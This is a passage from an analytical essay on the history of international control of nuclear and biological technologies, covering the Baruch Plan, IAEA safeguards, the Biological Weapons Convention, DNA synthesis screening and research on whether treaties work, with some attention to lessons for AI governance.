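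Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to begin with a ban. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would outlaw making or using atomic bombs. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time, countries would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six to punish violations severely. Two committees under the Security Council would oversee the exchange of scientific information and compliance with the treaty, and the veto would remain.

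American critics complained that this left each country to punish itself. Gromyko denied it at the end of July. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he told a committee of the commission that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but that no system of inspection could guarantee peace. Lilienthal's group also doubted inspection, but had concluded that nations should hand over their plants, while Gromyko concluded that they should rely on cooperation. His position gave the Americans little reason to destroy the only atomic bombs in the world.

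Removing the veto might have mattered less than Baruch thought. Delegates privately called the idea "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, thought it pointless, because if one country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. They add that Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise. A vote without a veto might have made a joint response quicker and more legitimate, but punishing the Soviet Union would still have meant risking war.

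On 30 December 1946, ten of the commission's members voted for a report based on Baruch's principles, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, described the result as a triumph for the American plan. But the report was only a recommendation, and it went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote, but he still insisted on a veto over punishment. The report noted that a grave violation might give other countries a right of self-defence, which was close to Wallace's argument.

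Kihss was far too hopeful in thinking that punishment was the only major point still in dispute. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, recounts that the Security Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. The negotiators reported a stalemate in May 1948 and suspended the talks in November 1949, after the Soviet test.

### Who gives up what first

The two governments also disagreed about the order in which control and disarmament should happen. Under the American plan, control would begin with raw materials, move on to production plants and reach explosives last. Barnard and colleagues set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, and Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the country to stop when the new agency opened. Baruch offered to stop production and dispose of existing bombs once the controls and punishments were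 working, while Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed within three months.

Whether disarmament or inspection came first, one side would be exposed. If the United States destroyed its bombs in the third month and inspectors reached Soviet plants in the twelfth, the Americans would spend nine months without bombs or information from inspections. If inspections came first, the Soviet Union would have revealed its sites while the United States still had its bombs. Smaller steps would help a little, since a country can give up bombs a few at a time, but the location of a secret plant is harder to reveal in stages. The United States could also rebuild its bombs, because its scientists would still know how, whereas the Soviet Union could not make a plant's location secret again.

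Wallace wrote in 1946 that the Soviet Union had two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what it wanted in the opening stage and then withdraw, losing little.

American officials also feared that sharing information would help other countries build a bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The Acheson–Lilienthal report conceded that any international control would probably hasten the end of the American monopoly, but held that the monopoly would end anyway. The Soviet delegation later offered to introduce the ban and the controls at the same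 time, but the two sides still disagreed about how far the controls should reach.

### Why the plan failed

One explanation for the plan's failure is that its terms were unfair to the Soviet Union, and that a fairer offer might have succeeded. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Wu similarly faults American negotiators for relying too much on a technical scheme and giving too little attention to Soviet needs.

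Others think Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, would have refused any offer. After August 1945 he had committed his country to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

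The Americans were not eager to give up the bomb either. They had sent most of their army home and saw the bomb as a substitute for troops in Europe. Many officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. By mid-1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the administration had lost hope, and both it and the Soviet government were negotiating for propaganda.

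Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for several reasons, and that removing any one of them would not have saved it. They add that goodwill might not have solved the problem of inspection, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets for its bombs. They think only very different circumstances could have led to agreement, such as equal military strength on both sides or a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior role. Their case about Stalin is persuasive, although they acknowledge that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and Gromyko's memory alone is weak evidence. The unfair terms gave Stalin a good reason to refuse, but he seems to have had others.

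Some of the nine lessons they draw for other powerful technologies are more encouraging. A frightening invention can make governments consider ideas they would normally dismiss, and even hard-headed officials may support such ideas for a time. In 1946 people with access to the president seriously discussed giving up the world's most powerful weapon. Scientists gave the idea much of its public standing, but also spent energy on a separate fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme.

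Other lessons are warnings about how governments behave under pressure. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and guarded its secrets, supported the publication of a technical history of it in August 1945. He thought it would be of little use to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. A failed proposal can also be reused as a threat. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, suggested bombing Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that these lessons come from a single historical case, and they list many ways in which AI differs from the bomb.

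### The IAEA's smaller bargain

President Eisenhower proposed something less ambitious in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would share it out for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote those uses. Countries that received its help had to let it check that they did not use the help for weapons. This gave governments a reason to admit inspectors they might otherwise have turned away.

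At first the IAEA checked only particular materials and plants, such as a reactor that one country had sold to another on condition that the agency inspect it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

The country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and gives the IAEA the designs of its plants. Plant operators then keep accounts of the material and report what comes in, goes out and remains. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's records. They also count and weigh items, take samples for analysis, seal containers and install cameras to monitor them between visits.

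The IAEA judges discrepancies against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships out 880 kg. Its books should show 220 kg, but the operator can find only 217 kg. The missing 3 kg may be stuck in the pipes, or it may never have existed, since a 1 per cent error in measuring the 900 kg would be 9 kg. That possible error is larger than a significant quantity, so inspectors cannot prove from the accounts alone that nobody has taken enough for a bomb, and they also depend on seals and cameras.

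If the country cannot explain a problem, the IAEA's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states. The Board can find by majority vote, with no member holding a veto, that the country has failed to comply with its obligations. It can then demand a remedy, withdraw the agency's assistance and suspend the country's membership rights. It must also report the non-compliance to the Security Council, which decides on any UN sanctions.

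The IAEA's founders let its Board find a country in violation without facing a veto, but the Security Council's permanent members could still veto any punishment by the Council. In 2011 the Board reported Syria to the Security Council over a suspected secret reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. Russia and China opposed action, and the Council took none. The Council had imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, when all five permanent members voted for them.

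Diplomats found a way around the veto when they agreed to lift those sanctions in 2015. If a party to the deal complained that Iran had seriously broken it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions. The WTO's founders had similarly required unanimity to reject a ruling. Britain, France and Germany invoked the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, and the procedure could not compel a great power to enforce them.

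### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA much wider rights to search the country. Inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha, where they had been checking declared material. Iraq was using several methods, including giant electromagnets like those American scientists had used in the Manhattan Project and later abandoned as inefficient.

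Iraq had also planned to take safeguarded reactor fuel and turn it into a weapon before inspectors could react. The accounting had worked as designed, but it mostly covered material that Iraq had chosen to declare. Lilienthal's group had foreseen much of this problem in 1946, when it warned about plants that inspectors would not know to look for.

The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which each country can choose whether to accept. A country that accepts it must tell the agency about its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, often a day or less. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium, which may reveal undeclared work.

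About 140 countries had brought the protocol into force by 2025. Its main weakness is that a government with something to hide can decline to join or stop applying it. Iran applied the protocol under the 2015 deal and stopped in February 2021. A refusal still gives other countries some information, especially if the government offers no good reason for it.

### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A country that buys reactor fuel abroad may worry that its suppliers will cut it off over a political dispute. It could protect itself by building an enrichment plant, but the same plant could later make uranium for bombs. The IAEA created a fuel bank to give countries less reason to build such plants. In late 2019 it took delivery of low-enriched uranium, which is suitable for most power reactors but not for weapons, and stored it at a metallurgical plant in Öskemen, Kazakhstan.

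The bank can hold up to 90 tonnes, enough to fill one large reactor. Donors gave about $150 million to set it up and run it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, provided $50 million with the backing of the investor Warren Buffett, and most of the rest came from the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway.

A country can buy from the IAEA's fuel bank only if its normal supply has broken down for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial, and it cannot find fuel elsewhere. It must also have a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material, and the IAEA's Board must have no compliance issue concerning it under consideration. The country pays the market price in advance, which lets the IAEA replace the stock. Like Bagehot's central bank, the fuel bank is meant for sound customers in a temporary crisis, but it charges no penalty.

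No country drew on the bank in its first five years. The commercial market has worked well enough that few buyers have needed help, and a government under investigation, which may have the most reason to fear a cut-off, does not qualify. Supporters can argue that the reserve is worth having even if nobody uses it. The stock is small relative to the needs of the more than 400 power reactors operating around the world. The bank shows that donors will pay for a reserve and agree on who may use it, but its managers have not yet had to choose between two buyers in urgent need when the stock cannot supply both.

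### Do the great powers exempt themselves?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. They must not give nuclear weapons to others or help non-nuclear states to make them, and they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards. Each has offered some civilian plants for inspection, but not its military programme. More than 180 other members have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and must open their peaceful nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

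Non-nuclear countries had reasons to accept the treaty's unequal terms. A government that gives up the bomb gains if its neighbours do the same, and the treaty also promises access to peaceful nuclear technology. Some countries already relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

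Despite the exemption for the five recognized nuclear powers, IAEA inspectors can still reassure one non-nuclear country about another. How much the treaty itself has slowed the spread of weapons is a separate, statistical question. The five powers have kept their arsenals, and many other members of the treaty accuse them of neglecting their promise to disarm. The 1946 plan would have placed the leading powers under the same authority as everyone else, but neither superpower would accept the risks. A government that mainly fears what the leading powers are building would find little in the IAEA's rules to restrain them.

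## Biotechnology: rules without inspectors, 1972 to 2026

Unlike the nuclear treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has the same rules for great powers and small countries. Every member promises to have no biological weapons, but the Convention has no agency to check. The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Kiribati became its 189th member in May 2025, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

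### What the Convention bans

Article I forbids members to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons designed to spread them. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans their use in war. Article I doesn't list forbidden germs, because the same anthrax culture can test a vaccine or fill a bomb. The ban depends instead on what a government intends to do with the material (Ward 2004, *The BWC Protocol*). It therefore covers organisms nobody had imagined in 1972, but an inspector who found a culture would still have to work out what it was for.

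The United States gave up little by agreeing to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. It had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, its planners thought germs unreliable on a battlefield, and it had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union still opposed foreign inspectors on its soil, as it had in 1946, so negotiators settled for a ban without them. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

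The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Russia used the complaints procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. In the UN Security Council, only Russia and China voted for an investigation, with three members against and ten abstaining.

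Few countries are thought to have built biological weapons, and the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the Convention with a major part in this. The Convention probably helped, although armies' doubts about the weapons may also be part of the reason.

### Why germs are harder to count than plutonium

Nuclear inspectors look for missing quantities. A country that has stolen 3 kg of plutonium cannot grow the other 5 kg it needs for a bomb, but it could grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample. With enough food and space, a culture that doubles every half hour will double 20 times in ten hours, turning one milligram into about a kilogram. A missing vial could therefore matter as much as a missing barrel. A government could also destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it afterwards.

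The equipment is no easier to judge. A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, can produce vaccine, animal feed or anthrax, and a small laboratory can do dangerous work without the huge plants that enriching uranium once required. Speaking for the United States in Geneva, Mahley (2001) drew a contrast with chemical weapons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*. The ingredients of nerve gas are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of plants make them, with equipment that inspectors can recognise. In biology, he said, almost any sizeable facility could switch to weapons work. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites.

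Biological programmes can still leave evidence, as UN inspectors found in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They learned that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq had no convincing explanation, and in July 1995 it admitted running an offensive programme. But the inspectors needed four years, and they had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country.

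### The protocol that collapsed in 2001

The discoveries in Iraq and the Soviet Union persuaded governments to try to add inspections to the Convention. In 1995 a body called the Ad Hoc Group began negotiating a legally binding protocol. Its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, issued a 210-page compromise draft on 30 March 2001. The protocol would have created an organisation of about 250 staff, according to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*.

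Members would have declared their past weapons programmes once. Each year they would also have declared their biodefence work, their highest-security laboratories and some other sites, such as larger vaccine plants. The organisation could have made up to 120 visits a year, at least half of them to declared sites chosen at random. The host country would have had two weeks' notice, the visiting team would have had no more than four people, and the host's own staff would have operated the cameras. No country would have received more than seven random visits a year, and drug factories would have been exempt for the first few years.

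A member that seriously suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation. A 51-country council would have had to approve any search of a suspect facility by a simple majority, with no veto. Investigators could have arrived 12 hours after giving notice, but the host could have taken up to 108 hours from that notice to let them in. The host could also have covered sensitive equipment and refused to let them take samples. If investigators found a violation, members could have suspended the offender's rights or referred the case to the Security Council.

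On 25 July 2001, Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States would not accept the draft and that no changes could make it acceptable. He argued first that visits would miss cheating. Countries would declare an almost random selection of the relevant sites, and visitors would see a random selection of those. Because the countries with the most declared sites would receive the most visits, he said, teams would spend most of their time in places unlikely to have weapons.

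Mahley's arithmetic is persuasive if the aim is to search every site that could make biological weapons. If a country had 10,000 such sites, a team making seven visits a year would need more than 1,400 years to see each of them once. But Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, expected a typical developed country to declare only tens of sites, chosen for their relevance. If it declared 40, the team could visit all of them in under six years.

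Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* appeared just before Mahley's speech and answered objections that American officials had already made. It argued that the aim was not to detect cheating with certainty. A government hiding a weapons programme would like to use a commercial plant as cover, because it could then buy equipment openly. If it had to declare the plant and might receive visitors, moving the work to a secret site would be safer, but would cost more and give foreign spies more to find. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the goal was greater openness, which could complicate cheating, rather than certain detection.

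His second objection concerned trade secrets. A competitor can work out from a plant's layout and capacity how much it makes and how efficiently, even if no visitor sees a recipe. A company that kept visitors out of a room might look guilty, and rivals could spread false accusations. Rosenberg replied that American companies already accepted more intrusive inspections under the chemical weapons treaty and from drug regulators. Other countries had reported on 12 trial visits, and every report concluded that hosts could protect confidential information. Because the hosts were cooperating, the trials are better evidence that visits can protect secrets than that they can detect violations.

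Mahley also feared for biodefence, or protection against germ attacks. The United States had declared the largest such programme of any country in the talks, and a full description of it could show an enemy where American defences were weak. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the government had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial parts to learn whether terrorists could do the same. Officials said the project was defensive and therefore legal. A foreign visitor would have struggled to tell it from the start of a weapons programme, which helps explain why Washington wanted secrecy and other governments wanted visits.

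The United States was responsible for some of the draft's weaknesses. Rosenberg points out that it had insisted on limiting biodefence declarations and banning sampling during visits, then complained that the text was too weak. Pearson and colleagues add that the draft should have been compared with the Convention as it stood, under which nobody could visit or investigate a facility. By that comparison, the draft was an improvement, unless the harm from false reassurance and lost secrets would have outweighed the benefit of greater openness.

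It is uncertain whether the protocol would have passed without the American refusal. About fifty governments had just supported it, although the Acronym Institute reports suspicions that some did so to gain political credit before the expected rejection. Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway, because any country could block a consensus. Russia wanted the protocol to define permitted quantities of germs, which might have given a weapons programme legal cover. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to limit richer countries' right to refuse exports of biological equipment. Tóth's draft gave neither side what it wanted, and these governments had not said they would accept it.

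In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The Convention's review conference adjourned for a year, and members did not resume negotiating a protocol.

### Four officials in Geneva

Members created an Implementation Support Unit for the BWC in 2006. It organises meetings, collects voluntary reports and helps governments write national laws, but it has no power to investigate. It began with three staff, and members approved a fourth post in 2022. The IAEA has 180 member states, slightly fewer than the BWC, but several hundred times as many staff as the unit. The comparison below also includes the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose 2025 budget figure comes from its draft budget (OPCW, 2024). The other staff and budget figures are approximate.

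| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Checks on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 2,500 | More than €400 million | 2,975 in 2022 |
| OPCW | 500 | €87.6 million | 241 a year before the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Organisation in the 2001 draft | 250 | Not stated | At most 120 a year |
| BWC support unit | 4 | $2 million, including meetings | None |

The IAEA also works on reactor safety, cancer treatment and farming, so its full budget overstates the cost of inspection. But the BWC's budget would not pay for even a small inspectorate. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025) reported estimates that a first phase of strengthening the treaty would cost two to three times the current budget, or roughly $4 million to $6 million a year. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2026) recorded that in February 2026 delegates agreed on a paragraph that would expand the support unit, but left the number of new staff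 blank.

### A ruling on genetically modified crops

Governments have been more willing to let an international body rule on disputes over trade in biotechnology. The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, though it never passed a law to that effect. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all grew such crops for export, complained to the WTO in May 2003. The case became known as EC–Biotech because the EU was then called the European Communities at the WTO.

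The WTO panel reported in September 2006, after taking advice from scientists. WTO rules on food safety and on plant and animal health let a country require approval before sale, but the country must decide without undue delay. The panel found that Europe had in effect suspended approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, causing "undue delay" in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. It also ruled against bans that six European countries had imposed on crops the EU had already approved, because the countries had not based the bans on a proper risk assessment.

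The panel ruled on whether European officials had followed their own procedures and had evidence for their bans. It did not decide whether genetically modified food is safe, or whether Europe may require special approval for it. Neither side appealed.

The ruling against delay had modest practical effects and did not make European governments or shoppers want genetically modified crops. Europe had resumed approvals in 2004, before the ruling, and continued to approve imports slowly. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, in return for regular talks with the EU. The United States asked for permission to retaliate, then suspended its request in 2008 while it watched European policy. In 2015 the EU let its members ban the growing of approved crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy, and more than half did so.

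Europe had also relied on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty that took effect in September 2003 and takes a different approach to uncertainty. It covers living modified organisms, such as seeds, that cross borders. Before the first shipment of a type of seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country, which assesses the risks and decides whether to allow it. If the country does not reply, the exporter may not assume consent. The country may refuse the seed even if scientists are unsure whether it would do harm. Crops for food or animal feed go through a simpler procedure, in which governments share their decisions through an online register.

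WTO rules also allow precaution, but on stricter terms. Suppose a country refuses a modified maize because nobody has studied its effect on local insects. The Cartagena Protocol lets the refusal stand until the exporter presents new information and asks for a review. WTO rules treat a refusal for lack of evidence as provisional and require the importing country to look for the missing evidence and reconsider within a reasonable time. The EC–Biotech panel held that once there is enough evidence for a risk assessment, remaining doubts do not by themselves justify a provisional ban.

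The panel declined to read the WTO rules in light of the Cartagena Protocol because some WTO members, including all three complainants, had not joined it. The protocol's preamble says that it does not change countries' rights under other treaties, but also that it is not subordinate to them. The protocol has more than 170 members but no court with automatic power to settle the conflict, so exporters that want a binding ruling go to the WTO. A new arbiter for biotechnology would face the same difficulty unless governments first agreed on who must prove what when the science is incomplete.

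### Checking orders for DNA

Instead of obtaining every gene from a living organism, laboratories can send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it back. In 2018 Canadian scientists published an account of rebuilding horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. Because a supplier sees each order before making the DNA, it can refuse a dangerous one without inspecting the customer's laboratory.

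A careful DNA supplier first checks who the customer is and whether the delivery address belongs to a real institution. Software then compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Many matches are harmless, because dangerous microbes share ordinary genes with safe ones. If the software flags the order, a biologist checks what the matching part does and may ask the customer why they need it. The supplier can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

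Several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders to a common standard. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation that opened in Geneva in 2024, offers free screening software to any supplier. Suppliers can run the software on their own computers, so they do not have to show customers' designs to a competitor or a foreign government. An international technical standard for screening also appeared in 2024.

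Shared screening standards are a form of licensing coordination without a treaty. If suppliers in Boston and Berlin both screen to the same standard, a university or funding agency can accept either one's checks. The arrangement lacks a licence that a government can withdraw. IBBIS cannot fine a supplier or stop it from trading, and most countries have had no law requiring suppliers to screen.

Consortium members are often said to control about 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make genes. That share is a poor measure of safety, because a malicious buyer would look for a careless supplier, and if one will fill the order, checks at all the others only delay the buyer. Screening also costs the careful companies money. If one order in 50 triggers an alarm, and clearing it takes an hour of a biologist's time at $75 an hour, screening adds $1.50 to the average order. That hardly matters for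 a $1,000 gene, but it is 7.5 per cent of the price of a $20 fragment.

Tests suggest that DNA screening has gaps. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology experiment described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The fragments were not a working virus, and assembling one takes skill, so the result shows a weakness in screening rather than an easy route to a weapon. Buyers can also divide an order among companies that do not compare records, and some laboratories own benchtop machines that make DNA. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Software makers then improved their tools, which caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

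Governments could close part of the gap by controlling who can sell in large markets, as they do with unsafe airlines. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise this requirement within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. Such rules can make screening profitable, but a supplier that sells only in countries without them would have little reason to start screening. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats screening as one of several defences, alongside outbreak detection systems and controls on AI models and biological data.

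### The talks on verification in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 BWC members set up a working group on seven topics, including scientific advice, help for poorer countries, and compliance and verification, a subject they had dropped in 2001. The group works by consensus, so one government can obstruct it. Russia had already objected to the rules for observers at the Convention's annual meetings, which prevented members from holding a substantive annual meeting, according to a further report by the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025).

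In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and pioneer an AI system to verify compliance. American diplomats in Geneva later described possible uses for the system, according to *The Invisible Inspectors*, a Malone News newsletter essay that favours the idea. The essay describes hypothetical software that would search DNA databases, scientific papers, equipment purchases, funding records and readings from air and water sensors for signs of a hidden programme. The US government does not appear to have published a design, a budget or a list of the data that countries would have to supply.

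Software could help decide which laboratories to investigate, but it would produce many false alarms. Suppose it monitors 20,000 laboratories, of which five are making weapons. If it detects four of the five and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest, about 200 of its 204 alarms will be false. Somebody would then have to visit the laboratories or demand an explanation, and the Convention gives nobody the power to do either. A government that kept its work off the internet and bought its equipment through a front company might not appear in the data at all.

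The American position in the talks has been less ambitious than the speech. At the working group's session in August 2026, the US delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the draft passage on verification, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project. If countries had no duty to supply data, an AI system would depend on public information and whatever governments chose to share. The White House has also lost much of its expertise. Its biosecurity team had about 30 people under President Biden and a handful in August 2026, according to UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* report.

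Lewis (2026) says in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that calls for an international agreement to stop people using AI to make biological weapons are disconnected from reality. The record since 1972 supports his doubts about reaching and enforcing such an agreement. It is weaker evidence against smaller steps, such as a panel of scientific advisers, which the working group came close to agreeing on in August.

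By the end of the August session, delegates had formally or informally accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft report's text, but every passage was provisional until members adopted the whole report. The remaining disputes included export restrictions, the role of consensus and who could pay into a fund for poorer members. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States opposed letting donors outside the treaty, such as the EU, contribute to the fund. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

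In November 2026 the Convention still had no independent inspectors (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The working group had scheduled its last session for 7–11 December, before a full review of the treaty in 2027. Its draft, even if every member accepted it, would set up another working group to discuss what verification might involve, but would not create an inspectorate. The chairman wanted the 2027 conference to put some of the group's decisions into effect immediately, because otherwise they might have to wait for the next review in 2032.

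## What studies had found by 2022 about whether treaties and agencies work

The histories of the WTO, the IAEA and the Biological Weapons Convention suggest why some international bodies influence governments more than others. But each is a single case, and several explanations usually fit it. Researchers have therefore also compared large numbers of treaties and agencies. Their results are discouraging for most subjects other than trade, although the data don't conclusively show why.

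### A review of 224 evaluations

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined other researchers' evidence on whether treaties had achieved their aims. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes a ten-year project in which his team went through 24,096 records and found 224 statistical evaluations. According to an interview in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, only about 82 of these gave results in enough detail to combine, and the team analysed 53 treaties. More than 250,000 treaties exist, so those that researchers had evaluated may be far from typical.

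In *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) planned to include any measurable outcome related to health or to the social conditions that affect it, such as war, poverty, pollution and trade. A fall in carbon emissions or a new tobacco tax could count.

To compare such different outcomes, the final review converted them into z-statistics. A z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. If two treaties were each estimated to cut pollution by 10 per cent, with standard errors of 2 and 8 percentage points, their z-statistics would be 5 and 1.25. Researchers usually look for a value of at least about 2, so they would report a clear effect only for the first treaty, even though the estimated cuts were the same size. The 2016 plan had chosen a different measure, which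 would have shown more about the size of the effects.

The review sorted treaties into six policy areas. Those on trade and finance were the only group to make consistent progress towards their aims. The other five groups dealt with security, the sea, human rights, environmental protection and humanitarian emergencies. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, acknowledge that many treaties in the other five either failed or lacked rigorous studies that could have shown a benefit. This is a weaker claim than their title, because failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none.

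Surprisingly, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's forerunner, had two of the largest intended social effects, reducing child labour and making migration to new member countries easier. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty in the review, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

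The team compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. On that view, the inspection protocol that governments abandoned in 2001 would have needed stronger penalties as well as laboratory visits.

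The evidence does not quite support such a firm rule. The average effect of oversight in human rights or environmental treaties is weak evidence of how well inspections of plutonium stocks work. Governments may also be most willing to accept penalties when they already intend to comply, in which case enforcement would be correlated with success without causing it.

The review also found measurable effects for treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the WTO, but not for those negotiated through UN agencies. However, the economic bodies mostly write economic rules, so it is hard to separate the effect of the forum from the effect of the subject. Negotiations with more governments tended to produce weaker results, perhaps because each additional government wanted a concession.

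### Would they have done it anyway?

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained why high compliance may be weak evidence that a treaty works. Governments prefer to join treaties that require what they already plan to do. Because of this selection problem, a researcher who counts how many members keep their promises will find high compliance even if the treaty has changed almost nothing.

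For example, ten countries might promise to cut a pollutant by 10 per cent when they had already planned to cut it by 9 per cent. If all ten did so, compliance would be perfect, but the treaty would have added only one percentage point to the cuts. If they had promised 30 per cent and managed 20, every country would have broken the treaty, yet it would have added 11 points. Downs and his colleagues used the word "depth" for how much change a treaty requires. They argued that deeper treaties need stronger penalties, because members have more to gain by cheating.

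They were answering a more optimistic school led by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American scholars who thought most violations came from unclear rules or a lack of money and skill. If that is right, an agency should help governments comply more often than it punishes them. Both explanations can be true for different members of the same treaty. A poor country may need help to set up a laboratory regulator, while a rich one with a secret weapons programme cannot blame a lack of money or skill.

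Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. If countries with severe problems join to get help, members will do worse than non-members even if the treaty helps them. The poor results for the children's rights convention could partly reflect which governments joined and when.

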